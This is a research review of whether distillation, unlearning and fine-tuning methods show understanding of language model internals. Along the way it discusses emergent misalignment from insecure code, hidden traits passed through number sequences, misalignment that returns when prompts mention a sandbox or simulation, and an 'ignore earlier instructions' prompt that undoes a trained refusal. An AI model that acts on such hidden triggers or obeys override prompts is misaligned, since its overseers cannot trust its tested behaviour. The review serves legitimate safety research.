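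*DUET* (2026) uses distillation with less compute, to turn a temporary instruction into a lasting change. An optimized prompt made a model refuse questions about Harry Potter, which lowered its score on them from 40.0 to 4.5, but an instruction to ignore earlier instructions brought the score back to 37.6. When a student trained to imitate the prompted model was given the same instruction, its score rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. This shows that the student resists a contrary prompt, which is a weaker standard than resisting further training.

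These methods weaken successful unlearning as evidence that a model is understood. Before them, one could argue that knowledge which resists relearning must have been removed at its source, and that whoever removed it must have known where the source was. Distillation into a new model meets the same standard with no account of the old model's internals, although it takes a lot of training because the student must also learn everything else the teacher knew. If a method removed knowledge as durably by changing a small part of an ordinary model, and changing a random part of the same size didn't work too, the result would be much harder to explain unless the method had found the right part.

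## Does a good distilled copy show that the teacher's mechanism was captured?

Ordinary distillation trains a student only on the teacher's outputs, so nobody has to know how the teacher works. Distillation could therefore make unlearning last without anyone locating the unlearned knowledge, and an accurate student is no evidence that anyone understands its teacher. An accurate student might still be evidence for the weaker claim that it contains the teacher's mechanism, whether or not anyone can describe it. But many students don't even copy their teacher's outputs very well.

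### Students that don't match their teachers

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) separates a student's accuracy from its fidelity, meaning how closely its predictions match the teacher's. Two models can agree often just because both are accurate. Suppose three networks, trained without using each other's outputs, are right on 55%, 75% and 95% of images. The 75% network must agree with the 95% network on at least 70% of images, while the 55% network can agree with it on at most 60%. Stanton and colleagues therefore compared each student with a control student distilled in the same way from a different teacher. The control often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as the teacher's own student did.

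The researchers also gave students the same architecture as their teachers, so that a perfect copy was possible. With a small network trained on handwritten digits, student and teacher agreed on over 99% of test images. With ResNet-56, a larger network, trained on photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80% even after the researchers added artificial images to the training data. When they added few images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which was possible only because the copy was imperfect, and its accuracy fell as its agreement with the teacher rose.

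Stanton and colleagues traced much of the problem to training, which failed to find weights that would match the teacher. After 5,000 passes through the data, one student agreed with its teacher on only 83% of the images it had trained on. They then started the student's weights part of the way from random values to the teacher's final weights. Starting a quarter of the way made little difference, but starting three-eighths of the way raised agreement to nearly 100%.

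Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, added a control that removes the teacher altogether. It keeps the distillation loss but replaces the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class. They also trained ordinary networks from the same starting weights as the teacher. These are results for ResNet-50 on small photographs in 200 classes, using a teacher trained on randomly altered images:

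| Training | Accuracy (%) | Predictions that differ from the teacher's (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 64.0 | 19.6 |
| Distillation, 90% weight on the teacher | 64.2 | 13.6 |
| Equal probabilities, 50% weight | 65.7 | 24.0 |

Distillation made the student more like its teacher, but the network least like the teacher was the most accurate. The equal probabilities acted as a regularizer by discouraging overconfident predictions. The result was different for a small language model trained on Shakespeare and a smaller ResNet on ImageNet, where distillation gave the best accuracy.

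Where students became more like their teachers, agreement rose more on the teacher's mistakes than on its correct answers. In the Shakespeare experiment, distillation raised agreement by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong and by just over 2 points where it was right. Some of this imbalance is expected, because models trained on the same labels already agree on many of the answers the teacher gets right. The shared mistakes are still useful evidence, since the students would not have learned them from correct labels alone.

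Later studies disagree about whether closer copying explains the benefits of distillation. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students that matched their teachers more closely also gained more accuracy on small datasets, though none matched perfectly. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation in language models between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher.

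### Traits passed on through number sequences

Distillation can also transfer things that nobody meant to copy. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a striking case in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random-looking numbers.
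2. Discard any answer that contains anything besides properly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answers "cat". Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports it in models that also process images, where it grew stronger with more data from the teacher. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), human readers and language models acting as judges find little or no trace of the bias in the training data in such cases.

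Nief and colleagues found that the effect in open models is fragile. They fine-tuned students with LoRA and varied its rank, which sets how many independent directions the added matrices can use. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction placed before a conversation. When they removed Qwen's default prompt before the test, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 13% of answers. For cats and eagles, applying the added matrices only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt recovered most of the effect.

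These results support calling the effect in the open models an artifact of LoRA. They are less informative about OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. In either case, the students acquired a preference without anyone knowing how the teacher represented it or which numbers carried it, so successful transfer doesn't require anyone to have identified what is transferred. A researcher who tested the students only on number sequences would not have noticed that anything else had changed.

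### What happened to GPT-2's circuits

To find out whether a student works like its teacher, researchers have to compare their internals. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, did this for GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, a public student with six layers instead of 12. Their main task uses prompts such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2.", continued until the model has to supply the next number. They found a circuit in each model by ablation, worked out what its main heads do, and matched heads with similar roles. The last two columns give the change in the model's preference for the right number (its logit minus that of a wrong number) when they ablated the head:

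| Role | Head in GPT-2 | Head in DistilGPT2 | Change in GPT-2 (%) | Change in DistilGPT2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect repeated items | Layer 1, head 5 | None found | −28 | – |
| Detect the numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | Layer 2, head 4 | −33 | −88 |
| Move them to the last token | Layer 7, head 11 | Layer 3, head 11 | −42 | −73 |
| Work out the next number | Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 4, head 1 | −35 | −78 |

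The student kept the broad procedure but reorganised it. One of its MLPs seems to combine the work of two in the teacher. The student also lacks a counterpart to a teacher MLP that pushed the answer towards repeating the last number, but its absence did no harm. The student depended much more on each remaining head, and Haskins and Adams found similar brittleness in distilled versions of BERT and Llama. However, a model with half as many layers has fewer components that can compensate when one is removed, so it might be just as brittle without distillation. Haskins and Adams didn't compare DistilGPT2 with a six-layer model trained without a teacher.

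Comparing circuits by hand is slow, so they also proposed an automatic alignment score. It gives each component an influence, the damage from ablating it divided by the damage from ablating the most important component. It then pairs each teacher component with the student component whose activity is most similar. If pair $j$ has similarity $s_j$ and influences of $t_j$ in the teacher and $u_j$ in the student, the score for $n$ pairs is

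$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j\,\big(1-|t_j-u_j|\big)$$

A pair with similarity 0.9 and influences of 1.0 and 0.8 contributes $0.9\times0.8=0.72$. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.95 on the number task. Adding enough random noise to the student's activations lowered the score to about 0.2, so the score is sensitive to severe damage.

But the two models also had a similarity score of 0.92 on IOI, the task of choosing between two names, which GPT-2 can do and DistilGPT2 can't. Haskins and Adams take such cases as evidence that performance gaps are a poor guide to internal similarity. These cases may equally be evidence that the score misses important differences, because it gives every component the same weight. GPT-2 has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so if the student lost the most important component completely and matched the rest perfectly, the score would still be $155/156\approx0.99$.

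*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) examined the same two models and found that one circuit was lost while another largely survived. On IOI, GPT-2 chose the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. One student head's attention pattern correlated at 0.65 with that of a teacher head that copies the right name, but the student head didn't favour that name. Similar attention patterns were therefore poor evidence that the heads had the same function.

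The surviving circuit completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. GPT-2 did this 94.0% of the time and DistilGPT2 87.3%. Head 1 in the student's layer 4 had almost the same attention pattern as head 1 in the teacher's layer 9, with an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives if its steps fit into the student's smaller number of layers. They present this as a candidate explanation because they studied only two circuits in one pair of models.

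A simpler explanation for the surviving heads is that the student inherited them in weights copied from the teacher. As Faumi and Sumanathilaka mention, DistilGPT2 began as a copy of every other layer of GPT-2. In all three matched pairs from the number task, the teacher's head and the student's have the same number within their layers. Heads have no natural order, so if the student had learned these roles from scratch, each pair would have a one-in-12 chance of matching, and all three would match about once in 1,700 cases. The student therefore probably inherited these heads. If so, their survival is weak evidence of what a student can learn from a teacher's outputs.

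### Training a student to copy a circuit

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, deliberately tried to transfer a mechanism. The students were Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and the teachers were fine-tuned versions of the 8-billion-parameter model. One task gives the contents of several boxes ("The apple is in box F") and asks what a particular box contains. The other tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. In one story, Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee and Bob fills a bottle with beer, and the student is asked what one of them believes about the other's container.

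The method works as follows:

1. Find the attention heads that make up the circuit for the task in the teacher and in the student.
2. Ablate these heads one at a time, measure the effect on performance, and pair each teacher head with a student head whose ablation has a similar effect.
3. Train only the student's circuit heads, between 11% and 15% of all its heads. The loss rewards the student for reproducing the teacher's answers and for making each head's activity resemble that of its partner.

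The paired heads may produce vectors of different lengths, so the method can't compare them number by number. It uses centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead. Let row $i$ of a matrix $X$ be the teacher head's output on prompt $i$, let $Y$ hold the student head's outputs on the same prompts, and shift every column to have an average of zero. In its linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

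where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is high when prompts that get similar outputs from one head also get similar outputs from the other. If both heads respond alike to all questions about box F and differently to questions about box G, their CKA can be close to 1 even though the numbers in their vectors have nothing in common. Rotating or rescaling one head's outputs doesn't change it.

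Wadhwa and colleagues compared this method with several others. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Training | Boxes, 1B | Boxes, 3B | Beliefs, 1B | Beliefs, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 72 | 55 | 58 |
| Whole model, on the teacher's answers | 75 | 78 | 60 | 63 |
| Whole model, on the teacher's probabilities | 76 | 78 | 61 | 64 |
| Circuit heads, on the teacher's answers | 73 | 77 | 59 | 62 |
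| Same, plus CKA with randomly paired heads | 58 | 63 | 49 | 49 |
| Same, plus CKA between whole layers | 75 | 79 | 61 | 63 |
| Same, plus CKA with matched heads | 77 | 82 | 64 | 65 |
| Whole model, on the teacher's fine-tuning data | 77 | 83 | 58 | 66 |

(The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for a few of these runs, by up to two points.)

Circuit distillation scored one to four points higher than standard distillation, which trains on the teacher's probabilities, and it changed far fewer weights. Its gains over training on the teacher's answers were statistically significant, but the test compares the answers of two finished models and doesn't account for variation between training runs. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter student directly on the data used to fine-tune the teacher did about as well in three of the four columns. That required neither a teacher nor a circuit,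 so someone who only wanted a better student would have had little reason to look for a circuit.

Random pairing was much worse than matched pairing, and even worse than no training. So it matters which heads the method pairs. But this control exaggerates the benefit of matching, because forcing a head to imitate an unrelated one does harm. Aligning whole layers is a fairer comparison, since it trains the same heads without harming them. Matching heads beat aligning whole layers by two or three points, and the difference was significant in every case except beliefs in the 3B model. This is modest evidence that Wadhwa and colleagues had identified corresponding heads.

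The results don't show that the circuit was the right part of the student to train. A suitable control would have trained an equal number of heads outside the circuit. The results also don't support any account of what the heads do, because the method paired heads only by the size of their effects. Ablating either of two heads might hurt performance equally for quite different reasons, and Wadhwa and colleagues call their matching heuristic.

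The 1B student trained on boxes was checked for the teacher's mechanism. Average CKA between paired teacher and student heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71, which is unsurprising because the loss rewarded it. Changes that the loss didn't directly reward are more informative. In the teacher, certain heads attend from the end of the prompt to the object in the right box. The student heads paired with three of these put 37% of their attention on that object before training, 44% after training on answers alone, and 56% after circuit distillation.

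They also patched connections from individual heads to the output to measure how much each head affected the answer. The rank correlation between partners was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training on answers alone and 0.55 after circuit distillation. The student's heads had therefore become more like their partners in role, although a correlation of 0.55 still leaves many differences. The low starting value suggests that the original matching was rough.

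### Tests for a copied mechanism

A stronger test is whether the student makes the teacher's mistakes. The box-tracking teacher was right 85% of the time and its best student 82%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about $0.15\times0.18=2.7\%$ of questions. If the student made all the teacher's errors, both would be wrong on 15%. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases. Shared errors are stronger evidence of a shared mechanism if the two models also choose the same wrong box.

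Shared errors alone wouldn't show that the copy captured the teacher's mechanism, because Mason-Williams and colleagues found that ordinary distillation also passes on errors. Ablating corresponding heads in the teacher and the copy would test their internals more directly. If the heads do the same job, the two ablated models should start giving the same wrong answers, not just lose similar amounts of accuracy. Researchers would need to test this on prompts that weren't used to pair the heads, or the agreement would partly reflect how they chose the pairs.

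The student should also behave like the teacher on new kinds of input, such as stories with many more boxes or with objects that move between boxes. If the teacher's mechanism fails beyond a certain number of boxes, a student with the same mechanism should fail in the same way. A student that still answers correctly beyond that number is a less faithful copy of the teacher, even though it may be the better model.

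On each of these tests, the student has to beat a matched control. For circuit distillation, the control should start from the same weights, train the same heads on the same data and use an alignment target that does no harm, such as whole layers. DistilGPT2 needs a different control because it began with layers copied from GPT-2. That control could be another six-layer model that starts with the same copied layers and trains on the same text without the teacher's probabilities. If its heads matched GPT-2's as well as DistilGPT2's do, the resemblance would have come from the copied weights and not from distillation.

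## Do clean updates require knowledge of the mechanism?

A clean update teaches a model something new and leaves the rest intact. An update can go wrong by making the model forget knowledge or skills it already had, or by teaching it something unintended, as when student models picked up a preference for cats from number sequences. Explanations of a model's internals have so far done little to prevent forgetting. They have been more useful for preventing unintended learning, but so have methods that don't require them.

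### Forgetting and its usual remedies

Fine-tuning causes forgetting because it changes many weights that also serve other tasks, while its loss covers only the new data and so doesn't penalize damage to those tasks. Researchers measure forgetting by testing the model before and after an update on something the update shouldn't affect, such as older tasks or general text. For general text they often use perplexity. The loss on that text is the logarithm of perplexity, so doubling the perplexity raises the loss by $\ln 2\approx 0.69$.

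James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a well-known remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), in 2017. It adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to the old task:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$, the Fisher information, is the average squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities with respect to that weight. If training on the old task has converged, moving the weight by $\delta$ raises the old loss by roughly $\tfrac12F_i\delta^2$. Suppose two weights have $F$ values of 10 and 0.1, and the new task only requires their sum to rise by 1. Moving each by 0.5 raises the old loss by about 1.26, while moving the first by 0.01 and the second by 0.99 raises it by about 0.05.

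Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates which weights the old task depends on, but it doesn't require knowing what those weights do. The original tests used networks that classified digits and played Atari games. For a large language model, EWC must store two extra numbers for every weight, and its approximation ignores interactions between weights.

Replay is a simpler method that mixes some of the old training data into the new. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues combined replay with a suitable learning-rate schedule and matched the results of retraining language models from scratch on all the data. They used 5% old data for a mild change in the data and 25% for a switch from English to German. But replay needs the old data or a good substitute, and the developers of many open models don't release theirs.

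Sparse memory fine-tuning, which Jessy Lin and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a model in which a large table of memory slots replaces an MLP, and each token uses only a few slots. To teach the model new facts, the method changes only the slots that the new text uses much more than ordinary text does. This lowered the model's score on a separate set of questions by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning. LoRA also trains few parameters, but they affect every input, whereas most inputs never use the changed slots. The method chooses slots by counting how often text uses them, so nobody needs to know what the slots contain.

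### Training only 30% of a model

Seth and colleagues tested directly whether a circuit shows which weights to train. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 500 BoolQ questions and tested it on 300 others. In one condition, training could change only the 30% of components ranked highest. In the matched control, it could change a random 30%, and in a third condition, the whole model. The original model's perplexity on general text was 11.05.

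| Ranking | Accuracy, top 30% | Accuracy, random 30% | Accuracy, all | Perplexity, top 30% | Perplexity, random 30% | Perplexity, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 69.7 | 66.7 | 67.7 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 14.2 |
| EAP-IG | 67.0 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 12.0 | 13.9 | 20.6 |
| EAP | 65.3 | 65.7 | 68.3 | 14.1 | 13.8 | 22.0 |
| Taylor (black-box) | 69.0 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 11.6 | 13.9 | 20.6 |

Choosing components by circuit worked no better than choosing them at random. IBCircuit's three-point lead over its random control is about the size of the sampling error for a single score on 300 questions. Across eight rankings and two models, accuracy averaged 0.1 percentage points lower with the chosen components than with random ones. Perplexity stayed at 12.0–14.1 with the circuit masks and 11.7–13.9 with the random ones, while full training raised it to 14.2–22.0.

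Seth and colleagues conclude that the budget protected the model, regardless of which weights were in it. The approximation behind EWC shows why this is plausible. If training moves every unfrozen weight by a similar distance, and each move adds a little to the loss on other text, then freezing a random 70% of the weights should prevent about 70% of the damage. As a rough check, the table shows that full training raised the loss on general text by 0.25, 0.62 and 0.69 in the three groups of runs, while training with random masks raised it by 0.06, 0.23 and 0.22. The random masks therefore led to 23%, 37% and 32% as much damage as full training, close to the predicted 30%.

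There was also little reason to expect a BoolQ circuit to protect other abilities. It ranks components by their importance to BoolQ, which doesn't show whether other tasks depend on them. EWC uses more relevant information because it ranks weights by their importance to what the model already does. A guided method might need both kinds of information.

The test was also a weak measure of learning. The model started at 41.3% under this scoring, and always answering "yes" would score about 62% if the test questions had the usual mix. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from losing a bias towards "no". Thirty per cent of the model is roughly a billion weights, which is plenty for 500 yes/no questions. Training far fewer weights might make the choice of weights matter more, although Jing Xu and Jingzhao Zhang found in 2024 that training a tiny random fraction of a model's weights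 could match LoRA if the learning rate was high enough.

The choice of features did matter in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026), which blocks selected sparse autoencoder features while fine-tuning ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text. Blocking features related to artifacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality, as a control, made them worse. This shows that the feature labels carried some information. But the task probably needed the mortality features, so blocking them was bound to hurt predictions. Blocking random features would have been a better test of how much the artifact labels contributed.

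### Removing a concept during training

The best case for guidance concerns unwanted lessons, and in particular emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on insecure code. The project against it that Google DeepMind and Marks describe is concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and compare its residual stream before and after.
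2. Find the main directions of change, or use sparse autoencoder features, and have a person or a language model interpret them by reading the text that activates them most.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, but remove the directions that represent the unwanted concept from the residual stream at chosen layers:

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h$$

4. Stop removing them once training is over.

The columns of $Q$ are the unwanted directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. If $h=(3,4)$ and the unwanted direction is $(1,0)$, removing it leaves $(0,4)$. Later layers receive nothing along that direction, so writing to it doesn't reduce the training loss, and the model has to fit the data in some other way.

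According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the roughly tenfold drop in misalignment that Marks reports came from tests on two models. The drop is good evidence that the chosen directions were related to misalignment, because the method depends on someone having interpreted them. It doesn't show that anyone understood the full mechanism, since nobody needed to know how the model computes those directions or how later layers use them.

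Schreiber and Goldstein propose a much simpler remedy, stopping training sooner. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each, and compared every model with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models became misaligned with both seeds. In the seven runs with misalignment, they looked for the last saved checkpoint at which the difference from the secure copy was not yet statistically significant. By then the models had learned 93% of the task on average, with at least 90% in five runs and 75% and 87% in the other two.

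Early stopping limits how far an update can go and, like a 30% mask, doesn't require developers to identify what to protect. But they must be able to measure the misalignment to know when to stop, a weakness CAFT might avoid. A difference may also be real before it becomes statistically significant. Schreiber and Goldstein accept that CAFT offers a better trade-off between learning and misalignment on the models its inventors tested, but point out that it takes interpretability work on every new model.

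### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the wording of training prompts to prevent a model from learning unwanted habits. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. They then added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it for testing. The resulting model answered in English but still often used capitals. When they instead added an instruction to capitalize, the model often answered in Spanish but without the capitals.

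Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training has less to change. This is consistent with how the loss works, since the gradient that raises a correct token's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.05 to 0.95, the gradient falls from 0.95 to 0.05. Capitals remain surprising, so the model still learns them.

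The same method worked for emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts sharply reduced misalignment from insecure code and two other datasets, and the models still learned the narrow tasks. Tan and colleagues also ran a well-matched control. A prompt telling the model that its code often contains a subtle error prevented misalignment, but a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors did not.

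In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that prompts worked better if they drew out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings. Someone can therefore choose a good prompt by watching what the model does, without looking inside it.

These results weaken the case that CAFT's success demonstrates understanding. Carefully chosen words can prevent misalignment just as carefully chosen directions can, and the placebo shows that the wording matters. In this case, passing a matched control shows that researchers correctly described the behaviour they wanted to prevent, but not which parts of the model produce it.

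### Comparing the methods

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) compared CAFT with inoculation prompting and several other methods in nine settings. In each setting, the training data showed one trait to keep and one to avoid. For example, the model had to learn to answer in French from dangerous advice about extreme sports, without becoming misaligned. Methods that simply stop the model from generalizing do badly under this design. One of these, which penalizes departures from the original model's output probabilities on neutral text, did worst overall.

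On average, CAFT offered a worse trade-off than inoculation prompting, but it did slightly better in three settings where a prompt couldn't draw out the unwanted trait. In one of them, the trait was writing in a cipher the model didn't yet know, so no instruction could make the cipher unsurprising.

Riché and colleagues tested a modified version of CAFT. They took the directions from a model trained on separate examples of the unwanted trait and used a language model to interpret them. They removed nothing at layers where the language model rated no direction relevant enough. A more careful human interpreter might have chosen better directions.

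Like inoculation prompting, preventative steering supplies the unwanted trait during training. It adds a direction that pushes the model towards the trait, then stops adding it after training. CAFT instead removes such directions during training. Both methods can reduce how much of the trait the model learns, because training gains less by strengthening a direction that is already present or has no effect. These results suggest that the direction is connected to the trait, but neither method requires an explanation of the connection.

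Riché and colleagues use an inoculation adapter, a set of LoRA matrices trained only on the unwanted trait. They attach it to the model and freeze it, train a second adapter on the task, then discard the first. This method and two variants had the best trade-offs on average, though the uncertainties were wide. Replacing the first adapter with random matrices of the same overall size worked no better than ordinary fine-tuning, and an adapter trained on an unrelated trait helped only a little. So what the adapter had learned mattered, even though nobody knew how it produced the trait.

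### Lessons that stay hidden

A model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt contains cues related to its training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that inoculation prompting can leave misalignment that appears in response to such cues. Riché and colleagues found that even "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" could bring the behaviour back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a version that uses an invented word in the training prompts. The resulting misalignment score was 0.21 with the default prompt, but rose to 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox, 0.43 for a simulation and 0.51 for quarantine.

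Inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in one reinforcement learning setting. But part of its success may come from teaching the model when to show a trait, which is a less clean update than teaching it not to have the trait. The trait could then return, much as an unlearned fact can come back with further training.

Riché and colleagues found no such triggers for their basic adapter in three settings, perhaps because they discard the adapter and no prompt can restore it. An automated search for harmful prompts also found none, which they call weak evidence. But one of the variants that kept more of the wanted trait had clear triggers.

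Looking inside the model helps predict when the suppressed behaviour returns. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal state on a new prompt with its state on the inoculated training prompts. The behaviour came back more often when the two states were more similar, and this similarity predicted its return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models. The prediction requires only a measure of distance between activations, not an account of what they represent.

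### Correcting a classifier

Sometimes the update is meant to remove one influence from a model's decisions. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, returned to the biographies that Marks and colleagues had used for SHIFT, in which gender and profession coincide in the training data. Their method, CircuitLasso, finds the features that best predict the classifier's target $y$ by minimizing

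$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(y,\,a^\top z) + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$$

Here $z$ holds the activations of the sparse autoencoder features at one layer, and $a$ gives each a coefficient. The second term drives most coefficients to zero. The rest works as in SHIFT: a person picks out the gender-related features and sets them to zero, with the option of retraining the classifier. These are the percentages of professions it identified correctly on balanced data:

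| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.1 | 94.7 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 94.2 | 96.0 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2 | 95.1 | 96.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.1 | 95.7 |

CircuitLasso was also faster. On the largest model it took 125 seconds and SHIFT took 1,056, not counting the time people spent reading features. Yin and colleagues attribute the small gain in accuracy to the features rather than to learning a circuit, and this test used only one layer. The first step is ordinary regression, so the only guidance comes from a person recognizing features related to gender.

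CircuitLasso's advantage over the concept bottleneck, which does not require anyone to interpret features, shrank from 10.9 points on the smallest model to 2.2 on the largest. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the two methods tied at 91.5% on the largest model. Yin and colleagues did not compare CircuitLasso with deleting gendered words, which had worked about as well as SHIFT. The update changes only the small classifier, not the language model, so it avoids most of the risk of forgetting.

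### Several changes in a row

A developer may edit a model's facts, remove dangerous knowledge and then compress the model for use on a phone. Later changes can undo earlier ones. Suppose an edit moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.53, and quantization then rounds weights to the nearest tenth. Both values become 0.5, so that part of the edit disappears.

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested 417 combinations of editing, unlearning and compression. If $\kappa_{AB}$ is a score after applying change $A$ and then change $B$, their two measures for a single setting amount to

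$$1-\max(\kappa_{AB},\,\kappa_{BA}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad |\kappa_{AB}-\kappa_{BA}|$$

The first measure is the error that remains in the better order, and the second is how much the score depends on the order. The paper's printed formula has a minimum where its description and results fit a maximum. Together, the two measures give the score in each order. The examples below use Llama-3-8B and batches of 50 edits. Wanda removed 25% of the weights, and GPTQ, a quantization method, stored weights in 4 bits.

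| Editing method | Other change | Edit success, better order (%) | Edit success, worse order (%) | Difference in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Wanda | 95 | 71 | 0 |
| LoRA | GPTQ | 58 | 21 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | Gradient difference | 99 | 32 | 18 |
| Fine-tuning | RMU | 100 | 99 | 1 |

In the first two rows, reversing the order made many of the edits fail but left MMLU almost unchanged, so a general exam is a poor test of whether an update was clean. The last two rows show that the outcome depends heavily on the unlearning method. Edits worked with RMU in either order, but with gradient difference most of them failed in one order.

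No single order of compression and editing worked best everywhere. With pruning, it was usually better to compress first, while with GPTQ it was better to edit first. Compressing a model generally made later unlearning harder.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues compared how well editing methods combine with compression. MEMIT, which relies on an account of where models store facts, came first in 14 comparisons, while the black-box methods, fine-tuning and LoRA, came first in nine and four. Many of those wins were narrow, however, and fine-tuning often did better under heavy compression. Since edits can succeed in layers that never stored the fact, MEMIT's small lead is not much evidence for its account of storage.

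These sequences are short compared with a model's working life. Damage can build up over thousands of edits, as it did with AlphaEdit in Yang and colleagues' tests. Long sequences also create a problem specific to guided methods. Kolbeinsson and colleagues suggest that compression may change how a model encodes its knowledge. If it does, an account that was correct before the first update may be wrong by the third, and researchers would have to recheck it each time they used it to choose what to change.
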